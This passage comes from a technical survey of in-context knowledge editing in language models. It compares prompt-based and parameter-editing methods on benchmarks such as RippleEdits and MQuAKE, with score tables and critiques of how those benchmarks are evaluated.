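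| Popular | 1,000 | False facts about subjects of much-read Wikipedia articles | about 7,400 | 25.6 |

A program made false facts by replacing the real object with another of the same type. It could change the capital of France from Paris to London, or Bill Gates's spouse to Ricciarda Cybo Malaspina. In the recent subset, the new facts are real news, yet the prefix still introduces them with "Imagine that".

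The subset sizes that Cohen and colleagues give in their text add up to 4,000 edits, but their abstract puts the benchmark at "5K". The released files probably explain most of the gap. *PropMEND* combined all three subsets and split them into 3,686 edits for training, 500 for validation and 500 for testing, for a total of 4,686, which rounds to 5,000.

Cohen and colleagues also checked 200 questions by hand. They found that 98.5% were grammatical and that all of them made sense, in that their parts were of the right type. No question asked for the capital of a person, for example. They didn't check whether the expected answer was the only reasonable one.

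A question counted toward a method's score only if the model gave the new fact when prompted for it directly, which excluded failed edits, and could already produce the stored facts the question relied on. For example, if a question about new siblings depended on who the new mother's children were, the model had to name those children before the edit. For the remaining questions, the model generated up to 20 tokens, and the answer was marked correct if the target or one of its aliases appeared anywhere in them.

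### Results for "Imagine that" and ROME

The table gives accuracy in percent for the recent, random and popular subsets, in that order. The figures are from the journal version of the paper. "Prefix" means the "Imagine that" sentence.

| Criterion | GPT-NeoX, ROME | GPT-NeoX, prefix | LLaMA-7B, ROME | LLaMA-7B, prefix | GPT-3, prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 27.2 / 61.6 / 36.4 | 48.3 / 78.6 / 37.5 | 16.7 / 54.3 / 22.0 | 59.6 / 71.1 / 57.2 | 33.3 / 69.0 / 31.0 |
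| Compositionality I | 54.3 / 49.4 / 29.4 | 29.0 / 90.0 / 92.4 | 47.8 / 35.5 / 37.4 | 74.8 / 73.8 / 85.1 | 100 / 83.3 / 86.1 |
| Compositionality II | 69.4 / 57.1 / 41.6 | 62.2 / 55.6 / 40.1 | 50.0 / 49.5 / 16.2 | 85.0 / 80.3 / 67.6 | 91.3 / 89.7 / 65.6 |
| Subject aliasing | 98.9 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 93.6 / 96.0 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Preservation | 98.4 / 30.8 / 100 | 99.4 / 100 / 100 | 97.6 / 17.8 / 100 | 99.5 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
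| Relation specificity | 80.3 / 50.7 / 50.8 | 80.7 / 61.9 / 74.4 | 59.3 / 38.9 / 20.6 | 77.9 / 69.6 / 78.0 | 73.1 / 100 / 83.8 |
| Average | 71.4 / 58.3 / 59.7 | 69.9 / 81.0 / 74.1 | 60.8 / 48.7 / 49.4 | 82.8 / 82.5 / 81.3 | 82.8 / 90.3 / 77.7 |

Averaged over the three subsets, the prefix beats ROME by about 12 points on GPT-NeoX and 29 points on LLaMA-7B. It leads on nearly every criterion on LLaMA-7B, but less consistently on GPT-NeoX. On GPT-NeoX, ROME is slightly ahead on the recent subset, mainly because the prefix does badly there on compositionality I, and the two methods are about equal on compositionality II for the random and popular subsets.

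Model size explains little of the difference between the prefix results. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, 25 times as many as LLaMA-7B, but its average is only about a point higher, and LLaMA-7B scores higher on the popular subset.

The averages also include two criteria that the prefix can hardly fail. A model that has just passed the filter by naming Prince's new brother will almost certainly name him again when the question uses Prince's full name. Preservation, where an answer counts if it names any one of the old objects, is nearly as easy. Without these two, GPT-3's average on the popular subset drops from 77.7 to 66.6.

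GPT-3 did well on most criteria but was weak on logical generalization, where it got 33.3% right on recent facts, 69.0% on random ones and 31.0% on popular ones. It could usually follow a chain through the new fact, but it often failed to give other facts that could be derived from it using the rules. LLaMA had a similar but smaller weakness. The high averages are therefore a poor guide to whether a model given a new fact in a prefix will update the rest of a family tree.

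Parameter editing has the same problem on somewhat newer models. Dong and colleagues tested MEMIT on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, both from 2024, using edits from the popular subset, and it scored 18.6% and 22.1% on logical generalization. When they used explicit rules to work out which other facts should change and edited those too, the scores rose to 58.7% and 55.8%. The same approach would work for a prefix, which can state derived facts along with the original one. But much of the reasoning would then come from the rules, so the benchmark would no longer measure whether the model can infer the consequences.

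### When the model declines to answer

To find out how the edits went wrong, Cohen and colleagues sampled 200 failures for each combination of method and model and sorted them into three groups: the model gave the old answer, gave a non-answer such as "unknown" or "a mystery", or wrote something wrong or unrelated.

| Model and method | Old answer (%) | No answer (%) | Wrong or unrelated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
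| GPT-2, ROME | 27 | 31 | 42 |
| GPT-2, prefix | 32 | 27 | 41 |
| GPT-NeoX, ROME | 24 | 40 | 36 |
| GPT-NeoX, prefix | 10 | 65 | 25 |
| LLaMA-7B, ROME | 20.5 | 45 | 34.5 |
| LLaMA-7B, prefix | 11 | 71 | 18 |

With the prefix, LLaMA declined to answer in 71% of its failures and gave the old answer in 11%. So in most of these failures, the prefix stopped the model from giving the old answer but didn't lead it to the expected new one. ROME produced more false statements, which may matter more to a user than a missing answer.

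Abstention may also explain why GPT-3 did worse than LLaMA on logical generalization. In a separate sample of 100 such questions, GPT-3 declined to answer 49% of the time and LLaMA 28%. (These shares are lower than the 71% above partly because they cover all responses rather than only failures.)

"Unknown" is sometimes a good answer. If someone asks us to imagine that a musician has a different mother, we may reasonably say that we don't know who his aunt would be, even if a rule applied to Wikidata yields a name. The scoring counts this answer as a failure. Such answers fit the finding in *EVEDIT* that counterfactual prefixes reduce certainty, perhaps more so in better reasoners, and they may be why a much larger model scored lower. But Cohen and colleagues didn't sort the abstentions by whether the prefix had left the question open, so we can't tell whether GPT-3 was cautious for good reason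 or missed an inference it should have made. A fuller description of the change would help in the first case but not necessarily in the second.

### What the filter hides

Like the similar check by Yao and colleagues, the filter keeps the test fair. It also means that LLaMA's average of 83% on the recent subset covers only cases in which the edit worked and the model already knew the connecting facts.

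For GPT-3 with the prefix, 665 of the 1,000 popular edits and 822 of the 2,000 recent ones counted as successful. Within these successful edits, 94% of the questions about popular edits and 55% of those about recent edits were usable. The excluded edits and questions don't count against the method, although a user could easily ask about them.

With GPT-2 and GPT-J, at most 20% of the edits were testable under the prefix, so Cohen and colleagues left both models out of the prefix results. Missing knowledge can't be the main reason so few were testable, because an average of 722 popular edits were testable on GPT-2 with the parameter editing methods. The prefix must often have failed to make the models give the new fact itself, so its consequences couldn't be tested. Leaving out these poor results makes the prefix look more effective than it was across all the models.

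The filter also gives each method its own set of questions. If ROME installs an edit and the prefix doesn't, only ROME is tested on the follow-up questions, so a method that succeeds mainly on easy edits can gain an advantage. The same problem arises on recent models in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which covers 100 popular edits in models that produce text by filling in masked tokens. Between 18 and 99 edits passed the check, depending on the model and method, and the paper warns against comparing the resulting scores directly.

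Liu and colleagues removed the filter in *PropMEND*. They tested the "Imagine that" prefix on Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from 2024, with all 5,223 questions about their 500 test edits, and had another model judge the answers. They also separated questions whose answer appears word for word in the edit from those whose answer doesn't.

| Kind of question | Number | Without prefix (%) | With prefix (%) |
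|---|---|---|---|
| Answer should reflect the edit and appears in it | 1,373 | 11.6 | 36.7 |
| Answer should reflect the edit but doesn't appear in it | 1,586 | 9.2 | 22.4 |
| Answer should stay the same and appears in the edit | 165 | 13.2 | 18.8 |
| Answer should stay the same and doesn't appear in the edit | 2,099 | 27.7 | 28.7 |

The prefix helped with both kinds of consequence, but the scores were far below the original study's averages of about 80%. Even when the right answer was in the prompt, the model gave it only about a third of the time. Overall, the prefix did not worsen the model's answers about facts that should have stayed the same.

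All RippleEdits scores should be read in light of how often the answer appears in the edit itself. In this test set, it did so for every question on compositionality II and subject aliasing, 55% of those on logical generalization, and 12% of those on compositionality I. When the answer is in the edit, a model can often get the question right by copying a name from the prefix, the same behaviour that produced wrong answers on IKE's neighbours. Compositionality I is therefore the better test of whether a model combines the prefix with stored knowledge, and LLaMA's 74% to 85% on it is perhaps the strongest result for the prefix in the original study.

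Scores without the filter are low partly because models don't know some of the related facts. Liu and colleagues describe a model that accepts Keir Starmer as prime minister but has never learned who his siblings are. They therefore built a second dataset, Controlled RippleEdit, from well-known things such as countries, events and languages. Each edit links an invented person or company to three real things. For instance, after reading that Adam Jacobson was born in the United States, the model has to name the currency of the country where he was born.

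On this dataset, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 8.0% without the prefix and 63.1% with it. On simple questions about the same real things, such as the currency of the United States, its accuracy fell from 91.2% to 86.2%. On a separate test set whose real things and relations did not appear in the dataset's training portion, the prefix raised accuracy from 9.1% to 51.9%. The rise from 22% to around 60% is not all due to better-known facts, because the researchers had also switched from Llama to Qwen, which made much better use of a prepended fact, and had briefly trained Qwen on similar facts. Still, Qwen almost certainly had no stored fact about where an invented person was born, so any reliable answer had to combine the prefix with stored knowledge.

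Dong and colleagues suggest three other ways to handle facts that the model doesn't know or has wrong or different information about. The first drops questions that the model can't answer from its own knowledge, which resembles the original filter. The second replaces the connecting fact with what the model takes to be true. If Wikidata places a university in one city and the model places it in another, the expected answer is based on the model's city. The third puts the connecting fact into the question, which tests reasoning but no longer tests recall. Each test measures something different, and someone choosing a method for practical use would also want the unfiltered score.

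### Entities that the model has never seen

A new entity raises fewer of these problems because there is no old fact to replace. Onoe and colleagues restricted their 2023 study to entities absent from the training data because the consequences of changing existing entities could become intractable. For example, renaming an organisation may affect facts about everything connected with it.

The Entity Inferences dataset tests what models can infer from a one-sentence definition. It has 170 multiple-choice questions, each with about ten options, about 85 television series, natural disasters and invented people. Some answers, such as a programme's genre, are explicit in the definition, while others require common sense. After reading that *Dracula* is a horror series, the model should complete "Dracula makes me feel" with "scared" rather than "athletic".

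The other dataset is 1,000 incomplete Wikipedia sentences from *Entity Cloze By Date* (ECBD), which Onoe and colleagues had introduced a year earlier. These are much harder. One says that Brexit and the end of something will probably have a large effect, and the missing words are "free movement", which the definition of Brexit doesn't contain. The entity's definition contains the missing words for only 29 of the 1,000 sentences, so the researchers also compiled ECBD-easy, 152 sentences whose missing words all appear in the definition.

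The results for GPT-Neo were as follows. Lower perplexity is better.

| Condition | Entity Inferences (accuracy, %) | ECBD (perplexity) | ECBD-easy (perplexity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No definition | 34.1 | 38.8 | 21.1 |
| Right definition in front | 60.0 | 22.5 | 3.2 |
| Random definition in front | 27.7 | 55.1 | 35.7 |
| Finetuned on the right definition | 57.7 | 36.8 | 12.1 |

On Entity Inferences, finetuning on the right definition reached 57.7% accuracy, close to the result with the prefix, but it reduced accuracy on questions about other entities by 15.9 points. The gap was much wider on ECBD, where putting the definition in the prompt lowered perplexity from 38.8 to 22.5, while finetuning on it lowered perplexity only to 36.8. The definition was therefore useful, but training on that one sentence did little to help the model use the information for harder inferences.

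The random definition, a control carried over from the earlier study, again made GPT-Neo worse, this time on all three datasets. GPT-2 XL showed the same pattern, scoring 32.9% on Entity Inferences with no definition, 64.1% with the right one and 26.5% with a random one. T5 rose from 42.9% to 73.5% with the right definition and stayed at 42.4% with a random one. But on ECBD-easy, both definitions lowered T5's perplexity from 14.3 to 13.6, so that gain can't be evidence that T5 used the facts.

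Copying matters here too. The definition contained the right answer for 92 of the 170 questions in Entity Inferences. On ECBD, the prefix helped much more when the definition contained the missing words, and most of the other sentences changed little. The large average improvement on ECBD therefore probably comes from a minority of sentences, and it doesn't show that the model could use the definition for almost anything it read about the entity. Many of the missing words may be impossible to infer from the definition. For example, a reader couldn't tell from the definition of the South Korean band Cravity that a prize in August 2020 was "their first award" since the band's debut.

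Both this study and the original RippleEdits experiments are dated, since their models are from 2019 to early 2023. The comparison of formats above included the newer Qwen3-4B, but it tested paraphrases and neighbours rather than consequences, so it is no substitute for rerunning RippleEdits.

Repeating the work on new entities also requires new data, because later models are trained on text about the old ones. *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* (2023) replaced the ECBD entities from 2021 with ones from 2022, so that models such as GPT-3.5 wouldn't have seen them in training. Current models are trained on several more years of text, so even the 2022 entities would mostly test their recall. The invented people in Entity Inferences should still be new to these models, unless the dataset itself is in their training data.

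## Can the model carry the fact through several steps of reasoning?

Suppose a prefix changes the author of the novel *Misery* from Stephen King to the actress Ellie Kemper, and a user asks which country the author of *Misery* is a citizen of. The prefix supplies only one of the two facts needed. The model has to interpret "the author of *Misery*" as Kemper rather than King, then recall her citizenship. This is harder than naming the new author, because the answer isn't in the prompt and the question doesn't mention Kemper.

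The example comes from Zhao and colleagues, who give the new answer as British. But Kemper is American, like King, so the right answer doesn't change. A multi-hop question tests an edit only if the edit changes the final answer, because otherwise a model that didn't use the prefix would still get it right. In another version of the example, the new author is Richard Dawkins, and "British" is correct.

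A chain can also have more than two links and contain several edits. Suppose a second new fact makes Kemper a citizen of Croatia, and the model must name the head of state of the author's country. The chain runs from *Misery* to Kemper to Croatia to Zoran Milanović. The model has to apply the fact about the book before it can identify the fact about Kemper's citizenship as relevant. Each link also adds a chance of error. A model that gets each link right 90% of the time, independently of the others, completes a chain of four only 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

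It helps to separate finding the facts from reasoning with them. Hua, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Propagation and Pitfalls*, write the probability of the right answer as a product:

P(a\* | q) = P(F\* | q) × P(a\* | q, F\*)

Here q is the question, a\* the answer that follows from the edit, and F\* the facts that lead to it. The first factor is the chance that the model brings up the right facts, and the second is the chance that it draws the right conclusion from them. A prompt that states every fact in the chain raises the first factor close to 1. Many of the high scores in this field come from such prompts, or from systems that search for the facts for the model.

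### A benchmark made of chains

Zhong, Wu and colleagues built *MQuAKE* (2023), the standard benchmark for multi-step questions about edited facts. Each case is a chain of two to four facts in which the object of one fact is the subject of the next. The benchmark edits one or more of these facts, and the expected answer is the end of the new chain. For instance, if an edit makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister, the answer to who is married to the prime minister should change too.

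Most papers use a set of 3,000 cases, 1,000 for each chain length, with about two invented edits per case. A second set, MQuAKE-T, has 1,868 cases based on real changes. It is easier because nearly all its chains have two or three links and it has only 96 different edits.

Each case has three phrasings of its question and counts as correct if the model answers any one of them correctly. This can raise scores considerably. If a model answered 30% of phrasings correctly, and its results on the three were independent, it would pass 1 − 0.7³ = 66% of cases. The real effect is smaller because the three phrasings share most of their difficulties. *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025) counts correct cases and correct questions separately, which most papers don't do.

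Researchers also vary how many cases' edits apply at once, but some edits in the original set conflict. In *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) list 998 of the 3,000 cases as conflicting, meaning that another case's edit makes the expected answer wrong. If all the edits applied at once, a system that followed every relevant one would score only about 67%. Liu and colleagues tested on the other 2,002 cases instead.

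### Splitting the question

Zhong and colleagues also proposed a prompt-based method, MeLLo. It keeps the edits as sentences in a store outside the model, and its prompt leads the model through a routine. For the question about the author of *Misery*, it would go like this:

1. The model writes a first sub-question, "Who is the author of *Misery*?"
2. It gives a tentative answer from stored knowledge, Stephen King.
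3. A search program fetches the edit most similar to the sub-question, which says that the author is Ellie Kemper.
4. The model judges whether this edit contradicts its tentative answer. Here it does, so the model adopts Kemper.
5. It writes the next sub-question, about Kemper's citizenship, and repeats the routine until it can answer the original question.

The search in step 3 always returns something. If the store holds no edit about Kemper's citizenship, the search may return one about somebody else's, and the model has to identify that edit as irrelevant.

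Zhao and colleagues list MeLLo's scores (%) on the 3,000 cases, according to how many cases' edits are in the store.

| Model | 1 case | 100 cases | 1,000 cases | 3,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 20.3 | 12.5 | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| Vicuna-7B | 20.3 | 11.9 | 11.0 | 10.2 |
| GPT-3 | 68.7 | 50.5 | 43.6 | 41.2 |

A store with one case holds only a few edits to choose from, so GPT-3's 48-point lead must come mostly from following the routine better and getting more of the unedited links right. GPT-3 loses 27 points as the store grows. Its reasoning ability hasn't changed, so the loss comes from fetching the wrong edit or from conflicts between cases.

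Newer models don't necessarily do better with MeLLo. In a 2025 comparison with 2,764 edits in the store, it scored 11.0% with Llama-3.1-8B and 1.2% with Qwen2.5-14B. Its prompt was written when models mostly continued text, so it may work poorly with chat models.

### Showing the model how to reason

Zhao and colleagues' method, RippleCoT, leaves the new facts in the prompt and adds five demonstrations, each with a new fact, a question, a "thought" and an answer. The thought spells out the chain of reasoning, for instance that Dawkins wrote *Misery* and is a citizen of the United Kingdom, so the author of *Misery* is British. The method picks the demonstrations whose questions most resemble the one being asked.

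They compared this with the plain "Imagine that" prefix (which they call IKE, though it omits IKE's demonstrations) and with the same prefix plus the instruction "Think step by step". The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model and test set | Plain prefix | With "Think step by step" | RippleCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, invented edits | 67.2 | 59.3 | 81.7 |
| GPT-J, real changes | 71.8 | 66.9 | 83.2 |
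| Vicuna-7B, invented edits | 20.6 | 20.0 | 87.3 |
| Vicuna-7B, real changes | 30.7 | 39.7 | 78.9 |

On the invented edits, RippleCoT beat the plain prefix by 14 points with GPT-J and 67 with Vicuna. The instruction to think step by step alone lowered GPT-J's score, so these older models needed demonstrations of the steps. Stronger models depend less on demonstrations. GPT-4o scored 79.1% with the instruction alone and 87.9% with the demonstrations, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 75.8% and 85.2%.

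It is less clear how much reasoning the scores reflect. A sample prompt from the paper asks for the capital of the country to which Lou Pearlman, a music producer, belonged. The prompt states that Pearlman is a citizen of India and then that the capital of India is Taloga, so the model doesn't have to recall or search for either fact. In other cases the model must recall some of the facts, but the prompt still supplies every edited one.

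The demonstrations also came from MQuAKE, so they resemble the test questions in wording and structure. When Zhao and colleagues had language models write the demonstrations without any MQuAKE examples, GPT-J's accuracy ranged from 69.5% to 80.8%, depending on which model wrote them. The lower figure is only two points above the accuracy with the plain prefix. When those models were given a few MQuAKE examples, accuracy returned to between 80.8% and 82.3%. Part of the gain therefore seems to come from the demonstrations' resemblance to the test questions.

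With the edits of all 3,000 cases in the pool, RippleCoT still scored 79.9% with GPT-J and 85.7% with Vicuna. These scores are hard to explain, because conflicts between cases should limit accuracy to about 67%. Either the search kept other cases' edits out of the prompt, or the method often missed an edit that would have led it away from the expected answer.

### Comparing, counting and sorting

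The wording of MQuAKE questions indicates which reasoning steps to take, as in "the spouse of the prime minister of the United Kingdom." Many ordinary questions don't indicate their steps, and Hua and colleagues built ReCoE, a benchmark of 5,037 questions, to cover six kinds of them.

One question is whether the Chicago Blackhawks or the Pittsburgh Penguins have won more Stanley Cups, ice hockey's main trophy in North America. In the dataset, Chicago has won six and Pittsburgh five. For questions like this, the edit swaps the subjects of the supporting facts, so the Penguins have six and become the correct answer. For questions about numbers, the edit changes the numbers.

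Hua and colleagues put all the changed facts into the prompt, so the test should mainly measure reasoning rather than recall. They tested Tülu, a 2023 family of models based on Llama. The score is the percentage of questions on which a model switched from the original correct answer to the new one. All columns except "direct" show results with step-by-step reasoning.

| Kind | Example | 7B | 13B | 33B, direct | 33B |
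|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superlative | What is the largest city in British Columbia? | 54.1 | 71.8 | 82.4 | 73.3 |
| Comparative | Which distilled spirit has an alcohol content of 35% or less? | 54.0 | 66.3 | 74.9 | 84.9 |
| Counting | How many symphonies did Beethoven compose? | 34.6 | 60.4 | 23.1 | 55.9 |
| Sorting | Sort Nanaimo, Victoria and Seattle by size. | 14.3 | 18.6 | 24.1 | 33.0 |
| Aggregation | How many states and provinces do the US, Canada and Mexico have altogether? | 20.9 | 25.9 | 18.2 | 46.7 |
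| Subtraction | How many more provinces does Mexico have than Canada? | 10.0 | 25.3 | 11.7 | 35.1 |
| Average | | 31.3 | 44.7 | 39.1 | 54.8 |

Using a larger model and reasoning step by step both helped on average, but even the largest model failed on more than half of the sorting, aggregation and subtraction questions. Superlative questions may be easier because the supporting facts are about the old and new answers, so the model mostly has to choose between two names, whereas sorting requires it to put the whole list in the right order.

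The score covers only questions the model answered correctly before the edit, so the failures aren't simply cases where it couldn't do the task. This also makes some of the samples very small. When answering directly before the edit, the 33B model got only 6.5% of the 509 aggregation questions right, or about 33, so the 18.2% in the table represents six questions. The model had answered more questions correctly with step-by-step reasoning, so the two 33B columns cover different sets of questions.

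These scores don't show why the models failed. A wrong total might be an arithmetic mistake, or the model may have used an old number from its training instead of the new one in the prompt. Current models are much better at arithmetic, so the low scores for sums and differences are best read as results for older models.

### When the new fact disturbs the plan

A new fact can also disrupt a model's reasoning. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Knowledge Injection for In-Context Knowledge Editing*, argue that models plan their reasoning partly around their stored knowledge. When a new fact contradicts that knowledge, a model may pause to resolve the contradiction, stop reasoning or switch to a different line of reasoning.

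They tested this with Llama-3.1-8B on 300 MQuAKE questions. The edit changes an object somewhere in the chain, but the relations stay the same. For the *Misery* question, the plan is "author, then citizenship" whoever wrote the book. They used GPT-4o-mini to extract the list of relations from the model's reasoning before and after the edit, and compared the two lists:

similarity = Σ sim(r₁ᵢ, r₂ᵢ) / max(n, m)

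Here n and m are the lengths of the lists, and sim is the similarity between the relations in position i, measured by a text-embedding model. If the edited model follows the original two steps exactly and then adds a third, the overall similarity is 2/3. No existing method scored above 0.65, and methods with higher scores also tended to be more accurate.

A score of 1 is a strict standard, since the same plan in different words would score lower. The correlation with accuracy also doesn't prove that changes of plan cause the errors. But the finding fits what Liu, Zhu and colleagues concluded from their own work, that showing a model an edited fact while it splits up a question can lead its reasoning astray.

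The proposed remedy, DecKER, has the model write the plan before it sees any edits. For the question "What is the occupation of the spouse of the author of *Three Sisters*?", the model writes that the author is blank 1, the spouse of blank 1 is blank 2, and the occupation of blank 2 is the answer. It also labels each blank with a type, such as "person". The system then fills in the blanks in order, searching the store of edits for each one. If an edit applies, the system puts the edit's object in the blank. Otherwise, the model fills the blank from its own stored knowledge. Here, an edit has made Frederick IV the spouse, so the system puts his name wherever blank 2 appears.

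DecKER uses the search scores to decide whether an edit applies. A high score for the best match and a clear lead over the second-best count as evidence that it does. If only one of these holds, the model decides. A longer version of the method generates six plans and keeps the answer from the one that seems most reliable.

The table compares DecKER with three other methods on a revised version of the 3,000 cases, with 2,764 edits in the store. *PokeMQA* (2023) splits questions as MeLLo does but uses a separate classifier to decide whether an edit applies. EditCoT revises the model's written reasoning. The GPT-4o-mini column covers only 300 cases and their edits, so its scores aren't comparable with those in the other columns.

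| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeLLo | 11.0 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 11.0 |
| PokeMQA | 16.8 | 7.1 | 2.3 | 51.3 |
| EditCoT | 36.0 | 26.2 | 37.0 | 46.7 |
| DecKER, one plan | 57.8 | 42.1 | 50.8 | 69.7 |
| DecKER, six plans | 59.0 | 49.8 | 56.6 | not tested |

DecKER leads by a wide margin here. Its lead is much smaller on MQuAKE-T, where it scored below EditCoT with Qwen2.5-7B (70.8% against 74.5%). Some of DecKER's advantage must come from the search scores rather than the separate plan, because accuracy dropped when Wang and colleagues let the model alone decide whether an edit applied.

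Planning first also assumes that the new fact doesn't require a different plan. This holds throughout MQuAKE, where every edit only replaces one object with another. It would fail for an edit such as "*Misery* has no single author".

### When the edit gets skipped

A model can split a question into sound steps and still miss the edit. Liu, Zhu and colleagues call this edit skipping and trace it to a mismatch between how the model splits the question and how the edit is worded.

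In one example, the question is where the current First Lady of the United States was born, and the store contains an edit about who is president. If the model splits the question too coarsely, with "Who is the First Lady?" as a single step, the search may miss the edit about the president, and the model then answers from what it learned in training.

The model can also split a question too finely. One edit states that *Danse Macabre* was created in France, and the question is about the political leader of its country of origin. If the model's first sub-question is who wrote the piece, it bypasses the edit. In another case, the edit puts Los Angeles in Asia, but the model's sub-question is which state the city is in. Both sub-questions are reasonable, so the problem is hard to fix by improving reasoning in general.

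IRAKE reverses the usual order by searching for relevant edits before splitting the question. It fetches the three edits that look most similar to the whole question, and the model picks the most helpful one, if any. IRAKE then shows the model that edit as a question without its answer, for example "Who is the president of the USA?" This makes the model more likely to split the question in a way that matches the edit, without showing it a statement that contradicts what it learned in training. IRAKE also shows the model how it solved a similar question. If the guided split leads to no edit, IRAKE can return to an unguided one.

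Liu, Zhu and colleagues report a final-answer score and a whole-chain score. The whole-chain score, which comes from *PokeMQA*, also requires every intermediate answer to match the expected chain. The results below are for Llama-3-8B on the 2,002 cases without conflicts, with the final-answer score before the slash and the whole-chain score after it.

| Method | Edits of 1 case | Edits of 100 cases | All edits |
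|---|---|---|---|
| MeLLo | 36.6 / 11.3 | 21.3 / 12.1 | 14.3 / 7.3 |
| PokeMQA | 48.2 / 33.6 | 39.1 / 29.9 | 36.8 / 25.0 |
| IRAKE | 65.3 / 46.3 | 58.5 / 48.5 | 55.2 / 44.8 |
| IRAKE without the guiding edit | 43.4 / 30.6 | 48.5 / 40.8 | 42.1 / 31.5 |

MeLLo reached the right answer in 37% of single-case tests but followed the expected chain in only 11%. Some of the other correct answers may have come from a different but valid way of splitting the question, and others from luck.

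The guiding edit accounts for 22 points of IRAKE's score with one case and 13 points with all cases. Methods and versions that found more of the relevant edits also answered more questions correctly, so the gain comes mostly from putting the right fact in the prompt. But IRAKE is slower, taking 14.6 seconds per case compared with 5.4 for PokeMQA.

Finding the edits is only part of the problem. Liu, Zhu and colleagues also tested 429 cases with four links and four edits, where the store contains every fact the model needs, so missing background knowledge can't explain the failures. With Llama, IRAKE got 52.5% of these cases right when the store held only the case's own edits, and 40.8% when it held the edits of all 429 cases. With GPT-4o-mini, it got 41.4% and 32.1%.

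### Supplying the unedited facts as well

Some systems also supply the links in the reasoning chain that the edits leave unchanged. *Consistency-Aware Parameter-Preserving Knowledge Editing Framework for Multi-Hop Question Answering* (Deng, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that stores ordinary facts in a knowledge graph, a network of fact triples, and puts each case's edits in a separate layer on top. For each sub-question, the system uses the edit layer if the subject or relation matches an edit, and the ordinary facts otherwise.

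On the original 3,000 cases, this system scored 78.0% with Llama-2-7B when only one case's edits were in force and 78.4% when all of them were. With GPT-3.5, a much more capable model, it scored 79.8% and 79.0%. The choice of model made little difference, presumably because the graph stores most of the needed facts and the search program handles much of the remaining work. When Deng and colleagues removed the retrieval component, the single-case score with GPT-3.5 fell from 79.8% to 53.3%.

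The score also stays level as edits accumulate because each question has its own layer, where edits from other cases can't interfere. Deng and colleagues justify this setup by pointing to applications in which different users need separate edits, but it wouldn't suit a single store of news shared by everyone.

Wang and colleagues treated access to unedited facts as an unfair advantage, so when they compared DecKER with RAE, another graph-based method, they changed RAE to make the model supply those facts itself. This version of RAE scored 54.3% with Llama-3.1-8B, slightly below DecKER. Looking up unedited facts is sensible in a practical system, but the resulting score doesn't measure whether the model can combine a new fact with its own knowledge.

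### Training the model to use the prompt

The highest recent scores come from CoT2Edit, a method that combines prompting with training. In *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) train a model once to reason step by step from whatever edited facts appear in its prompt, so new facts need no further training. They train it first on about 2,000 worked examples, then on a larger set that includes about 10,000 generated questions, rewarding correct answers in the right format.

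On multi-hop questions from about 7,200 MQuAKE cases, Llama-3-8B scored 92.0% after this training, compared with 65.4% with IKE and 78.7% with EditCoT. Qwen3-14B, a larger model from 2025, scored 92.2% after the training, 64.3% with IKE and 83.8% with EditCoT. It did no better than Llama-3-8B with IKE's demonstrations.

An ablation on CounterFact suggests that the training matters far more than the prompt. When prompted to reason about an edit in this format, Llama gave the new fact only 55.1% of the time without the training, compared with 93.6% after it. IKE, which shows an untrained model ordinary demonstrations, reached 90.4%.

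CoT2Edit's 92% and DecKER's 59% are not directly comparable. EditCoT scored 78.7% in the CoT2Edit study and 36.0% in the DecKER study, with closely related Llama models, so the tests must differ greatly in difficulty. Fu and colleagues define their multi-hop score as accuracy given the facts that support the answer, which corresponds to the second factor in the equation at the start of this section. Their training examples also came partly from MQuAKE, although they removed overlapping facts from the test set. The result is good evidence that training can teach a model to reason from stated facts, but it is weaker evidence about whether the model would find the right facts in a large store.

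### A practical case: changed library functions

Programmers face a version of this problem whenever a software library changes. Suppose a list-sorting function gains a new option for reversing the order. A developer can paste the new documentation into the prompt and ask for a program that needs this option. The model has to recognize that the task requires the option, combine it with what it knows about the rest of the language, and write code that runs. It may also have to override a tendency, learned from thousands of examples, to use the function the old way.

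*CodeUpdateArena* (2024) tests this with invented changes to library functions, each paired with programming tasks that require the updated version. No model can have learned these changes in training, but inventing them also makes them less realistic. Machine-learning libraries and web servers are hard to include because their code is difficult to test automatically.

Across three models, describing the update in the prompt did much worse than another simple method. By contrast, according to the paper, a prefix usually does well on facts about people and places. One likely reason is that a factual question often needs only a name, which the model may be able to copy, whereas a program has to use the new option correctly along with the rest of the code.

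Researchers still use the benchmark to compare a prepended description with training. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) does so with Qwen3-4B. It measures how often the model's code passes tests that require the new version of the function, so a workaround using the old one doesn't count. It also measures how well the model still does on HumanEval, a set of unrelated programming problems. These measures correspond to reliability and locality for ordinary facts, except that researchers run the code instead of searching the output for a name, so a model that merely repeats the new documentation would fail.

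## When does the model fall back on what it learned in training?

When a prefix contradicts a fact the model learned in training, the model has to override that fact while still using others it learned. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, illustrate this by asking which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. The model has to override the fact that Paris is in France but still use the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

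The model can fail in two opposite ways. It can ignore the prefix and answer "France", or it can follow the prefix where it doesn't apply, for instance by answering "Canada" when asked where the Eiffel Tower would stand if New York were in Canada. IKE's retain demonstrations guard against the second failure. A change that makes a model rely more on its prompt should reduce the first failure but may increase the second.

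### Yes-or-no questions about causes

Yamin and colleagues asked GPT-4o and the reasoning version of GPT-5 to assume that one event causes another, then asked them a yes-or-no question about causes. They used four kinds of premise. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

| Premise | Example | Question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
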